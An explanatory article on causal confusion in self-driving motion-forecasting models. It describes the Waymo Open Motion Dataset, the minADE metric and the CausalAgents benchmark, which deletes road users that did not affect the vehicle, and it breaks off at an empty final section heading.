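# Causal confusion in motion forecasting for self-driving cars: why predictions depend on road users that do not affect the vehicle

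## Motion forecasting and the idea of causal confusion

Motion forecasting, often called trajectory prediction, is the task of predicting where vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians will go over the next few seconds, given their recent movement, the layout of the road and the state of the traffic lights. A self-driving car's planner, the component that chooses the car's path, needs these predictions to keep clear of other road users. The forecasting models are neural networks trained on large collections of recorded driving.

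Since 2022, researchers have tested these networks by deleting from a recorded scene some road users that had no influence on a given vehicle, such as cars parked well off the road. The network's prediction for that vehicle often changes. The vehicle would have driven the same way without the parked cars, so the prediction must have rested partly on something other than the causes of the vehicle's motion. This kind of fault is called causal confusion, a term from the neighbouring field of imitation learning.

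### What a forecasting model receives and returns

Most of the tests use the Waymo Open Motion Dataset (WOMD). Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues built it from the recordings of Waymo's self-driving cars in six US cities and described it in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021). It holds over 100,000 segments of 20 seconds each, which they cut into 9.1-second scenes, sampled ten times a second. A model receives roughly the first second of a scene and must predict the remaining eight.

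The input has three parts. The first gives the position, heading, velocity and size of every agent (vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian) at each time step. The second is a map made of lines and polygons that mark lane centres, lane boundaries, road edges, stop signs, crosswalks and speed bumps. The third gives the current state of the traffic signals and the lanes they control. The scenes are crowded, with 46% containing more than 32 agents and 11% more than 64. In the simplest setting, each prediction concerns one target agent, so most of the agent data used to make it describes other agents.

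These durations are specific to the dataset, and other work uses different ones. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Waymo models on 447,000 hours of driving to predict the next 11 seconds of motion from the previous 5 seconds.

The model outputs a small set of paths, each with a probability. WOMD's standard challenge requires six per target agent, as *MotionLM* (2023) describes. Several paths are needed because a second of history rarely shows what a driver is about to do. A car that slows before a junction may turn right, go straight on or wait for someone to cross, and the recording contains only the option that the driver took. A model trained to minimise the average distance between a single predicted path and the true one would tend to predict a path between turning and going straight, which no driver would follow. Six paths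 can cover the main options, which researchers call modes.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual score is minADE, the minimum average displacement error. For one target agent, let $y_t$ be the true position at time step $t$ and $x_t^k$ the position at that step on the $k$-th of $K$ predicted paths. Then

$$\text{minADE} = \min_{k=1,\dots,K} \; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert x_t^k - y_t \rVert_2 .$$

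The metric takes the distance between each predicted path and the true path at every time step, averages it over the steps, and keeps the lowest average. When a model predicts several agents jointly, the metric also averages over the agents, as *WOMD-LiDAR* (2023) defines it.

Suppose a vehicle turned right and a model predicted two possible paths for it over three time steps. The path that goes straight is 1, 4 and 10 metres from the vehicle's actual positions, an average of 5 metres. The path that turns right is 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres away, an average of 1 metre. The minADE is the smaller of the two averages, 1 metre, even if the model gave the right turn a probability of only 5%. If a change to the input makes the model replace the right turn with a second path that goes straight, the minADE rises to about 5 metres.

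Ettinger and colleagues pointed out both weaknesses that the example suggests. The score ignores the probabilities, and it improves "artificially" when a model is allowed to return more paths. Researchers still commonly use it, and most of the deletion results are changes in minADE.

Their baseline experiments also show why designers include other agents in a model's input. A simple recurrent network that received only the target's own motion had a minADE of 2.63 metres for vehicles over 8 seconds. Adding the interactions between agents reduced this to 1.67 metres. When the input already included the road map, adding interactions helped less, reducing minADE from 1.54 to 1.36 metres. For pedestrians without the map, interactions made almost no difference (0.73 metres against 0.74). On average, other road users carry information about where a vehicle will go, but a model could achieve this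 average gain while still relying on many road users that do not affect the vehicle.

### How the models are built

Motion forecasting models differ in detail but share a basic structure, which *Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso and colleagues, 2026) describes as an encoder, an interactor and a decoder.

The encoder summarises each agent's recent states as a vector, which is a list of numbers. The interactor then mixes information between agents, now usually by attention. For each agent, the network computes a weight for every other agent from their two vectors, then adds a weighted sum of the others' information to the agent's own vector. After several rounds, the target agent's vector depends on every agent in the scene. In *Recall to Predict* (2026), for example, attention runs among the agents and, in parallel, among the map elements and traffic lights, before a final stage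 combines the two. The decoder turns the result into paths. In *SHARP* (2026), which has a typical decoder, $K$ learned query vectors, one for each path, collect information from the encoded scene by attention, and two small networks convert each query into a path and a probability.

Some models depart from this pattern. MotionLM and the models of Baniodeh and colleagues build a path step by step from a fixed vocabulary of small displacements, much as a language model produces text word by word, and *DONUT* (2025) has no separate encoder. All these designs are trained to predict paths close to the recorded ones. If a large attention weight on some agent reduces the error on the recordings, training will favour it, whether the target was giving way to that agent or the agent merely tends to be present when targets behave in a certain way.

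### Causal confusion in imitation learning

Imitation learning produces a controller, or policy, from demonstrations by an expert. Its plainest form, behavioural cloning, treats the problem as prediction: given what the expert saw, output what the expert did. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, identified a way in which this goes wrong even when the predictions are excellent. (Their text mostly says "causal misidentification"; the title's phrase is the one that stuck.)

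A thought experiment illustrates causal confusion. Two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings. Network A receives a camera image that shows the windshield and the dashboard, and network B receives the same image with the dashboard masked out. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both networks fit the recordings well. On the road, B drives properly but A does not, despite having more information, because A has learned to brake when the light is on. With a pedestrian ahead and the light still off, nothing prompts A to start braking.

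The brake light can help to predict braking, even though it is an effect of braking, because braking lasts for many video frames. If the light is on in this frame, the driver was braking a moment ago and is usually still braking, since the pedestrian is still there. De Haan and colleagues divide the components of the input into causes of the expert's action and nuisance variables, which have no effect on the action but can correlate with it because the previous state and action influence what comes next. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, distinguish this problem from that of unobserved confounders, which the expert perceived but the learner cannot, such as a horn that the cameras do not pick up.

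Intervening on a variable, rather than only observing it, can distinguish a cause from a nuisance variable. Suppose that in the recordings the driver brakes in 95 of every 100 frames with the light on, and in 2 of every 100 with the light off. These observed frequencies are written $p(\text{brake} \mid \text{light})$. Suppose an engineer then rewires the bulb and switches it on and off at random. A driver who watches the road brakes as often with the bulb on as with it off. The probability of braking under this intervention is written $p(\text{brake} \mid do(\text{light}))$, where *do* means that somebody set the value from outside.

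Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain the same distinction with a lawn sprinkler and a slippery pavement. The season affects both how long the sprinkler runs and how much it rains. Looking only at days when the sprinkler happened to run for ten minutes therefore selects for certain seasons and their rainfall. Turning the sprinkler on by hand for ten minutes avoids this selection, because the action cuts the link between the season and the sprinkler. De Haan and colleagues proved, under mild assumptions, that a learner must have the right causes if it correctly answers every such *do* question about the expert. Behavioural cloning trains only on the observational question, and answering that question well does not guarantee that the learner has the right causes. *GABRIL* (2025) notes that no explicit mechanism makes the policy rely on causes.

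This is also why the standard test on held-out data, recordings that developers kept back from training, fails to reveal the problem. The same drivers made those recordings in the same cars, so the light comes on with the brake there too. The correlation breaks only when the policy drives and its own actions determine whether the light comes on.

De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect on five simple control tasks by adding the previous action to the input. In the Atari games, they printed it as a symbol in the image. All the policies reached near-zero error on held-out demonstrations, but those with the extra information either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the policies without it or never did. In Pong, the policy with the extra symbol had lower held-out error but scored worse at the game, so choosing between the two by held-out error would have selected the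 worse policy.

For driving, they drew on an experiment in *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Devin and colleagues, 2019). Wang and colleagues trained policies on 2.5 million frames from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, with the game's navigation system as the expert. The policies received a camera image and an overhead sketch of nearby vehicles and pedestrians, and in some versions the sketch also showed the car's own past positions. Each policy then drove ten times at each of eight locations that were not in the training data.

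| Overhead view | Past positions shown | Perplexity on held-out data | Distance between interventions | Interventions per 100 m | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of travel | No | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |
| Direction of travel | Yes | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| North up | No | 0.969 | 235.85 | 1.70 ± 1.14 | 2.46 ± 2.18 |
| North up | Yes | 0.853 | 96.70 | 2.56 ± 0.98 | 6.60 ± 6.32 |

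Perplexity here measures how badly the policy predicts the expert's actions, so lower is better. In the direction-of-travel view, the comparison de Haan and colleagues reproduce, adding history improved perplexity from 0.989 to 0.834. But when driving, the policy with history covered about half as much distance between interventions as the one without (144.92 against 268.95; the table gives no unit) and had more collisions per 100 metres (6.49 against 3.38).

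De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence of causal misidentification in realistic settings, which overstates it a little. The spread in the collision figures is almost as large as the figures themselves, although the north-up versions show the same pattern. Wang and colleagues had a simpler explanation, that behavioural cloning overfits to the expert's data. Nobody intervened on the history to test whether the policy relied on it in the way the brake-light story requires. The table does show that the held-out score ranked the policies in the wrong order.

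Later papers found the same problem but disagreed about its cause. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) reported causal confusion in a more realistic driving simulator. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) describes a common form of the problem, in which a car that has begun to brake goes on braking, but attributes it to feedback, because the policy's own actions lead it into situations unlike those in its training data, where its errors are concentrated. On this view, causal confusion is the correct explanation only when the expert responds to something hidden from the learner.

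The most recent evidence suggests that the data are the cause. In *BPP*, Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to type a seven-digit code, which requires keeping track of how many buttons it has pressed. They added a training term that made the network predict this number. Accuracy rose on held-out demonstrations but fell from 86% to 18% on the robot's own attempts, and the success rate fell from about 56% to 19%. They conclude that the demonstrations cover too few of the histories a robot can encounter, and that changing the training objective does not fix this.

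### What carries over to forecasting

When researchers score a forecasting model on recorded driving, there is no feedback loop, because its predictions do not affect how the cars move. The model cannot steer itself into unfamiliar situations, so feedback cannot explain its failures. Its inputs still change because the mix of agents differs from scene to scene. For example, cars in a parking lot set back from the road may be correlated with slow driving in the training data, because parking lots and low speed limits are both common on shopping streets. A model can then use the parked cars as a sign of slow traffic without losing accuracy on that data. Early on a Sunday, the lot is empty but the speed limit is the same, so the model may predict that cars will drive faster than they do.

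The parked cars correspond to the brake light in the earlier example, and deleting them from the scene corresponds to rewiring the bulb. Testing on held-out data again fails to reveal the fault, because WOMD's training and test scenes come from the same body of recordings and contain the same correlations. Forecasting is also not completely separate from imitation learning. Baniodeh and colleagues train a single model both to forecast other agents and to plan for the autonomous vehicle (AV) itself, and once a model's output steers the car, that output affects what the model later receives as input.

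The forecasting literature mostly uses terms other than "causal confusion". *Towards Robust and Adaptive Motion Forecasting* (2021) had already treated "spurious correlations" in forecasting as a causal problem. *Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first benchmark based on deleting agents that human labellers had judged irrelevant. It uses the term "spurious features" for patterns that fail to generalise to new environments, and neither mentions causal confusion by name nor cites de Haan and colleagues. Causal confusion still fits its subject in the sense that matters for a deletion test: a model relies on an input that correlates with the outcome without causing it, and the error shows when that correlation no longer holds. Running such a test requires knowing which agents had no effect on the target, and a recording of a drive does not contain that information.

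## How researchers decide which road users matter and delete the rest

A recording can't show how the AV would have driven if one of the other road users had been absent. Roelofs and colleagues at Google and Waymo therefore asked people to judge which agents had affected its driving. They added these judgements to WOMD as labels and used them to make altered copies of its scenes. They named the resulting benchmark CausalAgents, and a version of the paper appeared at the robotics conference ICRA in 2024.

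### Marking the agents that matter

The labellers worked on WOMD's validation data, a held-out 15% of the dataset. Each labeller watched a 20-second segment in a web-based 3D viewer and typed the identification numbers of the causal agents into a box, though a few entries could not be read as numbers. Models receive shorter, overlapping scenes cut from these segments, so labelling whole segments avoided repeated work and gave the labellers more context. But it also means that an agent that affects the AV only in the eighteenth second counts as causal in every scene cut from the segment, including scenes that end before then.

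The instructions defined a causal agent as one "whose presence would modify or influence human driver behavior in any way". This included agents whose likely actions would affect the driver. For example, a pedestrian at the kerb who might step out is causal if a driver would slow down, even if the pedestrian never moves. An agent is non-causal if a driver would behave the same way with or without it. Labellers marked the causal agents rather than the non-causal ones because there are usually fewer of them and they tend to be closer to the AV.

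Overlooking a causal agent distorts the test more than marking an irrelevant one. A parked car wrongly marked as causal stays in the scene, where it does no harm. But if a labeller overlooks a cyclist to whom the AV was giving way, the test deletes the cyclist, and a model that sensibly changes its prediction appears to be at fault. Roelofs and colleagues therefore told labellers to include doubtful cases. They also had five people label each segment and treated an agent as causal if any one of them had marked it.

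The single-vote rule protects well against carelessness. If each of the five labellers independently overlooked a given causal agent 30% of the time, all five would overlook it only about 0.2% of the time ($0.3^5$). But they watched the same footage under the same instructions, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. All five could miss an influence that is hard to see in the footage.

Roelofs and colleagues did not expect labellers to trace chains of influence, so they accepted in advance that some indirect causes would go unmarked. If the AV is following a line of five cars and the first one brakes, the others may brake in turn until the AV has to brake too. Labellers needed to mark only the car directly in front of the AV, so the other four can count as non-causal, although a driver who saw brake lights at the head of the line might well slow down early.

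### What the labels look like

On average, the labellers marked 13% of the agents in a scene as causal, and in 93% of scenes they marked fewer than 30%. Causal agents were on average 28.4 metres from the AV, compared with 49.4 metres for all agents. Cyclists were the most likely to be marked causal, followed by vehicles and then pedestrians. Roelofs and colleagues suggest this is because cyclists usually share the road with the AV and do not keep to lanes the way cars do, while many vehicles are parked and many pedestrians are on sidewalks.

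Most causal agents received votes from all five labellers, but 24% received only one. Requiring two votes would lower the average share of agents counted as causal from 13% to roughly 10%. A single vote may come from an attentive labeller who noticed something the others missed or from an overcautious one, and there is no way to tell which from the counts. Roelofs and colleagues published each labeller's list separately, so other researchers can apply a stricter threshold, but all their own results count an agent as causal if it received at least one vote.

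*Beyond Simulation* (Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues, 2025) provides some outside evidence that the labels capture real interaction. The researchers studied neural networks that simulate traffic. Waymo's simulation challenge does not always score every agent that is causal to the AV, so they used the CausalAgents labels to add the missing ones. In one experiment, they forced the AV to repeat its recorded path while a simulator called TrafficBots V1.5 controlled all the other agents. The realism score shifted by 0.042 on average for the causal agents, against 0.025 for the challenge's standard set. We would expect this difference if the labels pick out agents that interact with the AV, though agents that are merely close to it might show the same pattern.

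### Four ways to empty a scene

Every agent in WOMD has a "valid" flag at each time step. The flag is normally false when the sensors had no measurement, for example because a truck blocked the view. To delete an agent, Roelofs and colleagues set its flag to false at every time step. They leave the map, the traffic signals, the other agents and the AV's recorded path unchanged.

This works only if the model's code ignores all data whose flag is set to false. If the code read the stored positions anyway, the model would still receive the "deleted" agents, and its predictions would look perfectly stable. Roelofs and colleagues checked that each model they tested ignored the flagged data, and the instructions published with the data include the same check for other users.

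The researchers made four altered copies of the validation data. An invented scene shows how the copies differ. The AV is turning right at a junction with 40 other agents around it, which is not unusual for WOMD. Five of them, close to the average share, affect the AV: the car ahead, a cyclist alongside, two pedestrians on the crosswalk and a double-parked van the AV has to steer around. The other 35 do not: 22 parked cars, three cars waiting at a red light throughout, six cars driving away on the far side of the junction and four pedestrians walking along the sidewalk.

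| Deletion | Rule | Deleted in this scene | Left in this scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| RemoveNoncausal | Delete all non-causal agents | 35 | The 5 causal agents |
| RemoveNoncausalEqual | Delete as many non-causal agents, chosen at random, as there are causal ones | 5 of the 35 | 5 causal, 30 non-causal |
| RemoveStatic | Delete every agent that does not move by more than 0.1 metres | 26: the parked cars, the waiting cars and the van | 4 causal, 10 non-causal |
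| RemoveCausal | Delete all causal agents | 5 | The 35 non-causal agents |

The main test, RemoveNoncausal, deletes the road users that did not affect the AV. Everything that influenced the AV's turn is still in the scene, so a prediction of the turn should stay the same.

RemoveNoncausalEqual is milder, and it allows a fair comparison with RemoveCausal because both delete the same number of agents. However, it can easily miss a dependence on a specific agent. If the model's prediction depended on one parked car, a random choice of five agents from 35 would include that car only one time in seven. The average change under this deletion can therefore be small even when the model depends strongly on a few irrelevant agents.

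RemoveStatic's 0.1-metre threshold allows for sensor noise. The method needs no human labels, so developers can also apply it to the unlabelled training data. But it deletes the double-parked van along with the parked cars. Without the van, the AV might have taken a straighter line, so a changed prediction is not necessarily a mistake.

RemoveCausal checks whether a model responds to other agents at all. Its error scores are hard to interpret because predictions can only be compared with the path the AV drove when the five causal agents were present. Without pedestrians on the crosswalk, the AV would probably have turned sooner, and a model that correctly predicted this would score worse. Roelofs and colleagues recommend only RemoveNoncausal and RemoveNoncausalEqual as benchmarks and treat the other two as baselines.

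### The invariance condition

The reasoning behind the main test can be written as an equation. Let $X$ be the scene, $Y$ the path that the AV actually drove and $f$ the true relationship between them. A change $\Delta X$ to the scene, such as a deletion, is non-causal if

$$f(X + \Delta X) = f(X) = Y.$$

In the invented scene, the AV makes the same turn with or without the 35 irrelevant agents. A model $\hat f$ is robust if its prediction $\hat Y$ is equally unaffected by every non-causal change:

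$$\hat f(X + \Delta X) = \hat f(X) = \hat Y \quad \text{for all non-causal } \Delta X.$$

The second condition compares one prediction with another, so a model can satisfy it and still be wrong. A model that predicted "straight ahead at the current speed" for every scene would be perfectly robust but would miss every turn. Robustness figures therefore mean little without the model's accuracy and its response to RemoveCausal. No tested model met the condition exactly. Under RemoveNoncausal, the models' average absolute change in minADE was 25–38% of the original minADE.

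The first condition treats driving as a function that assigns exactly one path to each scene. Real drivers are less predictable, and an agent can change the probability of a manoeuvre without changing what the driver did on that occasion. If the AV happened to pass the pedestrian at the kerb at its normal speed, the pedestrian is non-causal under the equation, but a labeller who followed the instructions would mark the pedestrian as causal. The instructions are broader than the equation here, which is safer because more agents stay in the scene.

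### Judging influence and measuring it

Nobody knows $f$ for real traffic. *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (Rahimi, Luan and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers cannot observe the same agents in the same situation both with and without a neighbour. They therefore have to assume that $f(X + \Delta X) = f(X)$ in every altered scene, based on the labellers' opinion.

They also gave their opinion about a human driver, but the vehicle may have been driving itself. *Motion*, Waymo's specification page for the dataset, describes the recordings as an "unlabeled mixture" of manual and autonomous driving. Some of the recorded paths therefore came from Waymo's software, which may have slowed down for things that a person would ignore. Because the recordings are unlabeled, researchers cannot exclude those scenes.

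Researchers can instead measure how much each agent influences a driving program. Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo (2026) did this in *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis*, using Autoware, an open-source driving system, at a simulated T-junction. They compared the path Autoware planned at an empty junction with the path it planned when one car was present. A car about to turn across its route shifted the plan by 6.1 metres on average. A car that stopped to give way did not shift it, although human annotators of an earlier dataset had marked such a car as important. Lusvarghi and colleagues conclude that annotators' common sense can differ from what the vehicle responds to. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (Lusvarghi and Gozalvez, 2026) likewise argues that human annotations cannot reliably show how much an object affects a model's output.

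Lusvarghi and Gozalvez measured relevance by deleting objects one at a time from the input of PlanT 2.0, a neural network that learned to drive by imitation. They counted an object as relevant if deleting it changed the planned speed by more than 2.0 metres per second or the planned path by more than 1.5 metres, because merely reordering the objects in the input can cause smaller changes. If such a network slows down because of cars in a distant parking lot, and deleting one of them changes the plan by more than either threshold, the method counts that car as relevant. The method accurately shows what the network depends on, but a test for causal confusion must also establish whether the network *should* depend on it. That requires a standard from outside the model, and human labels provide an imperfect one.

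Measuring influence by deleting one agent at a time can also miss agents whose effects overlap. Roelofs and colleagues give the example of two pedestrians who both block the AV's path. Deleting either one changes nothing, because the other is still in the way, so both appear irrelevant. Lusvarghi and colleagues describe the same problem with two approaching cars, so they add cars to an empty junction instead of deleting them from a full one. But adding agents one at a time can miss those that matter only when another is present. A car in the next lane has no effect on an AV with a clear road ahead, but it matters when a stopped van forces the AV to change lanes. A person watching the complete scene can recognise both situations. Rahimi and colleagues still criticise RemoveNoncausal for deleting agents as a group when the labellers judged them individually.

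### The effect of an almost empty street

In 93% of scenes, RemoveNoncausal deletes more than 70% of the agents around the AV, so a model trained on full streets receives a nearly empty one. If its prediction changes, the model may have relied on particular irrelevant agents, or it may handle sparse scenes badly because it has seen few of them. Both would be faults, since streets do empty at night, but they might need different fixes. RemoveNoncausalEqual helps distinguish the two explanations because it leaves the scene almost as crowded as before.

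*ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) reuses the labels on about 45,000 WOMD scenes. It holds out the 15% of scenes with the most non-causal agents, trains models on the rest, unaltered, and tests them on the held-out scenes after deleting all the non-causal agents. This makes the deletions as large as possible, but the held-out scenes may also differ from the others in their roads and manoeuvres. One baseline model received only the AV's own past movement, so deleting other agents could not affect it, yet its minADE was about 6% higher on the held-out scenes than on the validation scenes. Part of any model's drop in accuracy on this benchmark may therefore come from harder scenes rather than from the deletions. Roelofs and colleagues avoided this problem by testing each model on the same scenes before and after deletion.

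### Why the AV is the target

CausalAgents has labels for only one target agent, the AV. Roelofs and colleagues explain that the camera and laser recordings show the street only from the AV's position. Labellers could tell roughly what mattered to the AV, but not what the driver of a car 60 metres away could see. The agent that mattered most to that car might be hidden from the AV behind a truck, and so missing from the data.

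This is a serious restriction, because a forecaster in a working self-driving car mostly predicts other road users, while the planner chooses the car's own path. Ahmadi, Mercurius and colleagues (2024) used the same labels to test their own model in *Curb Your Attention*, but the danger they describe comes from mispredicting another vehicle. One car follows another towards a junction, and they move almost identically until the rear car turns left. A model that relied on the correlation might predict that the rear car will keep following the front car, and the self-driving car could then collide with the rear car as it turns. CausalAgents cannot reveal this mistake, because nobody labelled which agents matter to the rear car.

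Results for the AV probably carry over to some extent to predictions for other road users, because the same kinds of network make both. Roelofs and colleagues also included versions of two models trained to predict all agents, not just the AV, which is closer to how a deployed forecaster works. However, they scored these versions only on the AV's path.

Labelling other targets by hand would be expensive, because WOMD's standard task involves predicting up to eight agents per scene and each would need its own set of judgements. Waymo's *Robust behavior prediction neural networks through non-causal agent based augmentation*, a patent on the same method, mentions simple rules as a cheaper option. These rules use an agent's distance from the target, its direction of travel and whether it is moving, so they could work for any target without labellers. But a rule that treated every stationary vehicle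 as irrelevant would delete the double-parked van.

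## How much prediction error changes when irrelevant road users are deleted

Roelofs and colleagues tested three forecasting networks, in six variants, on WOMD's validation scenes and then on the same scenes without the non-causal agents. Deleting these agents raised the average error by 2–8%. The benchmark's headline figure is much larger, at 25–38%, but it measures the size of the change in each scene's error relative to the original error, so it counts decreases in error as well as increases.

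### Gains, losses and Abs(Δ)

When agents disappear from the input, all six of a model's predicted paths can shift, and the closest one may end up farther from the true path or nearer to it. Over thousands of scenes the gains offset the losses, so the average error can stay almost the same while individual predictions change a great deal. Roelofs and colleagues found that the error fell in a large share of scenes, and they therefore introduced a measure that ignores the direction of each change. If $m_i$ is the minADE in scene $i$ with all agents present and $m_i'$ is the minADE after the deletion, then over $n$ scenes

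$$\text{Abs}(\Delta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lvert m_i' - m_i \rvert .$$

Relative sensitivity expresses Abs(Δ) as a percentage of the average error on the unchanged scenes:

$$\text{relative sensitivity} = \frac{\text{Abs}(\Delta)}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i} \times 100\% .$$

Five invented scenes show how Abs(Δ) differs from the change in the average error. All figures are in metres.

| What the AV does | minADE before | minADE after | Change | Absolute change |
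|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives straight on | 0.20 | 0.22 | +0.02 | 0.02 |
| Follows another car | 0.30 | 0.27 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Turns left | 0.60 | 0.33 | −0.27 | 0.27 |
| Stops at a red light | 0.25 | 0.26 | +0.01 | 0.01 |
| Turns right | 0.55 | 0.92 | +0.37 | 0.37 |
| **Average** | **0.38** | **0.40** | **+0.02** | **0.14** |

The average error rises by about 5%, from 0.38 to 0.40 metres, because decreases totalling 0.30 metres in two scenes offset three quarters of the 0.40-metre total increase in the other three. Abs(Δ), which averages the sizes of the changes regardless of direction, is 0.14 metres, and the relative sensitivity is 0.14/0.38, or about 37%.

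The left turn counts towards Abs(Δ) even though deleting the agents made its prediction more accurate. Those agents did not affect the AV's turn, so the improvement means their presence had been making the prediction worse. Like an increase in error, it shows that the model relies on irrelevant agents.

Relative sensitivity divides the average change in minADE by the average minADE, instead of averaging the percentage change in each scene, so that a few easy scenes don't dominate the result. For example, when the AV stands still throughout a scene, the minADE may be only a centimetre, and a change of three centimetres would count as 300%.

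The minADE in these tests is an average of three scores, for the first 3, 5 and 8 seconds of the path. This makes late mistakes look smaller. Suppose deleting a road user leaves the closest predicted path unchanged for five seconds but then sends it down the wrong road, which adds 3 metres to the 8-second score. The other two scores stay the same, so the reported minADE rises by only 1 metre.

### The 2022 results

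MultiPath++, the largest of the three networks at 125 million parameters, processes each agent's history with a recurrent network. Wayformer (42 million) and SceneTransformer (15 million) use attention. MultiPath++ and Wayformer represent the scene relative to the target agent, while SceneTransformer uses a single coordinate system for all agents.

Roelofs and colleagues trained each network to predict only the AV. They also trained "-All" versions of MultiPath++ and SceneTransformer to predict all agents. SceneTransformer-All has a marginal version, which predicts each agent separately, and a joint version, in which each of the six outputs is one possible future for all the agents together. When the AV is the only target, the marginal and joint versions are the same model.

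The table gives their results for RemoveNoncausal, which deletes every non-causal agent. The percentage rise in the average is calculated from the two columns before it.

| Model | minADE before (m) | minADE after (m) | Rise in average | Abs(Δ) (m) | Relative sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.376 | 0.395 | 5.1% | 0.141 | 37.5% |
| SceneTransformer | 0.250 | 0.265 | 6.0% | 0.067 | 26.8% |
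| Wayformer | 0.393 | 0.406 | 3.3% | 0.101 | 25.7% |
| MultiPath++-All | 0.900 | 0.945 | 5.0% | 0.226 | 25.1% |
| SceneTransformer-All, joint | 0.493 | 0.504 | 2.2% | 0.170 | 34.5% |
| SceneTransformer-All, marginal | 0.305 | 0.328 | 7.5% | 0.081 | 26.6% |

The headline range of 25–38% comes from the last column, which counts both increases and decreases in error. MultiPath++ scores 37.5% on this measure, but its average error rose by about 5% when the irrelevant agents were deleted. Later work by Ahmadi and colleagues makes the two figures easier to confuse by calling the same ratio a "performance drop rate", although it includes every scene in which performance improved.

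The rise in average error and the relative sensitivity can rank models in opposite orders. The joint SceneTransformer had the smallest rise in average error, 2.2%, but the second-highest relative sensitivity, 34.5%. The marginal version's average error rose by 7.5%, but its relative sensitivity was lower, at 26.6%. Choosing between the two by the rise in average error alone would favor the joint version, even though its predictions depended more on irrelevant agents.

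A model can improve its relative sensitivity by being less accurate. Training MultiPath++ on all agents instead of only the AV lowered its relative sensitivity from 37.5% to 25.1%, the best figure in the table, even though the absolute change grew from 0.141 to 0.226 metres. The percentage fell only because the model's ordinary error more than doubled, from 0.376 to 0.900 metres, so neither measure is sufficient alone. Roelofs and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's accuracy and its relative sensitivity.

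### How gains and losses balance in MultiPath++

For MultiPath++, the error fell in 43.0% of scenes under RemoveNoncausal. Averaged over all scenes, the increases in error minus the decreases equal the change in average error in the table, 0.019 metres, and the increases plus the decreases equal Abs(Δ), 0.141 metres. The increases therefore come to 0.080 metres per scene and the decreases to 0.061.

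Dividing the gains by the 43% of scenes that improved, and the losses by the remaining 57%, gives an average change of about 0.14 metres in each case. The average error rose because more scenes got worse than got better. Deleting the irrelevant agents therefore largely moved the closest path about, without a strong tendency to make it worse.

This helps explain why ordinary benchmark scores barely reflect the problem. Roelofs and colleagues also reported that, for MultiPath++, the distance between the closest path's end point and the true one rose from 0.853 to 0.895 metres. Its miss rate, the share of scenes in which no predicted path comes close enough to the true one, rose from 6.4% to 6.7%. Its mean average precision, which also takes the probabilities of the paths into account, fell from 0.554 to 0.524. This measure fell for all six variants, although Wayformer's fell only from 0.546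 to 0.539. A gain in one scene can cancel a loss in another in all of these averages, so they could be just as misleading as the average minADE.

### Comparing the four deletions

RemoveNoncausal changed prediction error almost as much as deleting the agents that did affect the AV. The next table gives Abs(Δ) averaged over the six variants. Its third column gives the average rise or fall in their minADE, calculated from the published values before and after each deletion.

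| Deletion | Average Abs(Δ) (m) | Average change in minADE (m) | MultiPath++ scenes with lower error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RemoveCausal | 0.145 | +0.042 | 42.7% |
| RemoveNoncausal | 0.131 | +0.021 | 43.0% |
| RemoveStatic | 0.089 | 0.000 | 51.0% |
| RemoveNoncausalEqual | 0.051 | +0.003 | 49.6% |

For the SceneTransformer trained only on the AV, deleting every agent that did not matter changed the error by 0.067 metres on average, almost as much as deleting every agent that did matter (0.068 metres).

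This comparison makes the models seem unable to tell the two groups apart because RemoveNoncausal deletes far more agents. When RemoveNoncausalEqual deleted only as many non-causal agents as there were causal ones, prediction error changed by an average of 0.051 metres. Deleting the causal agents changed it by 0.145 metres, nearly three times as much.

Although the two groups are equal in number, causal agents are much closer to the AV on average, so a model that gave the most weight to nearby agents would produce a similar gap. Some of the change in predictions under RemoveCausal is also correct, but the score counts it as error. The threefold difference therefore shows that the models give causal agents more weight, but not that they have learned which agents are causal.

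RemoveNoncausalEqual leaves the street almost as crowded as before, yet relative sensitivity was still between 8% and 16%, depending on the model. Part of this sensitivity must therefore come from dependence on particular agents, not just from the scene being unusually empty.

The average change in minADE shows a difference between causal and non-causal agents that is not visible in Abs(Δ). RemoveCausal raised the average error by 0.042 metres, twice the 0.021 metres for RemoveNoncausal. By the same arithmetic as before, MultiPath++'s error under RemoveCausal rose by an average of about 0.18 metres in the scenes that got worse and fell by an average of about 0.12 metres in those that improved. Removing the causal agents takes away information that the model was using well, whereas removing the non-causal agents produces rises and falls of about the same size.

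Deleting the agents that the AV was responding to reduces the error in 42.7% of scenes, which Roelofs and colleagues call counter-intuitive. The error probably falls this often because many drives contain little interaction. For example, a labeller may have marked the car ahead as causal even though it kept a steady speed and a generous distance, and the AV's path is just as easy to predict without it. Any small shift in the six predicted paths is then about as likely to bring the closest one nearer to the true path as to move it farther away.

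The RemoveStatic results show most clearly why average error is a poor measure of how much predictions change. Over the six variants, the average change in error was almost exactly zero, and all three SceneTransformers became slightly more accurate. The joint version's error fell 6%, from 0.493 to 0.462 metres, but its Abs(Δ) was 0.118 metres, or 24% of its original error. A developer who checked only the average would conclude that deleting the stationary agents had helped, and would miss that predictions for many individual scenes had changed considerably.

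### A few scenes change a great deal

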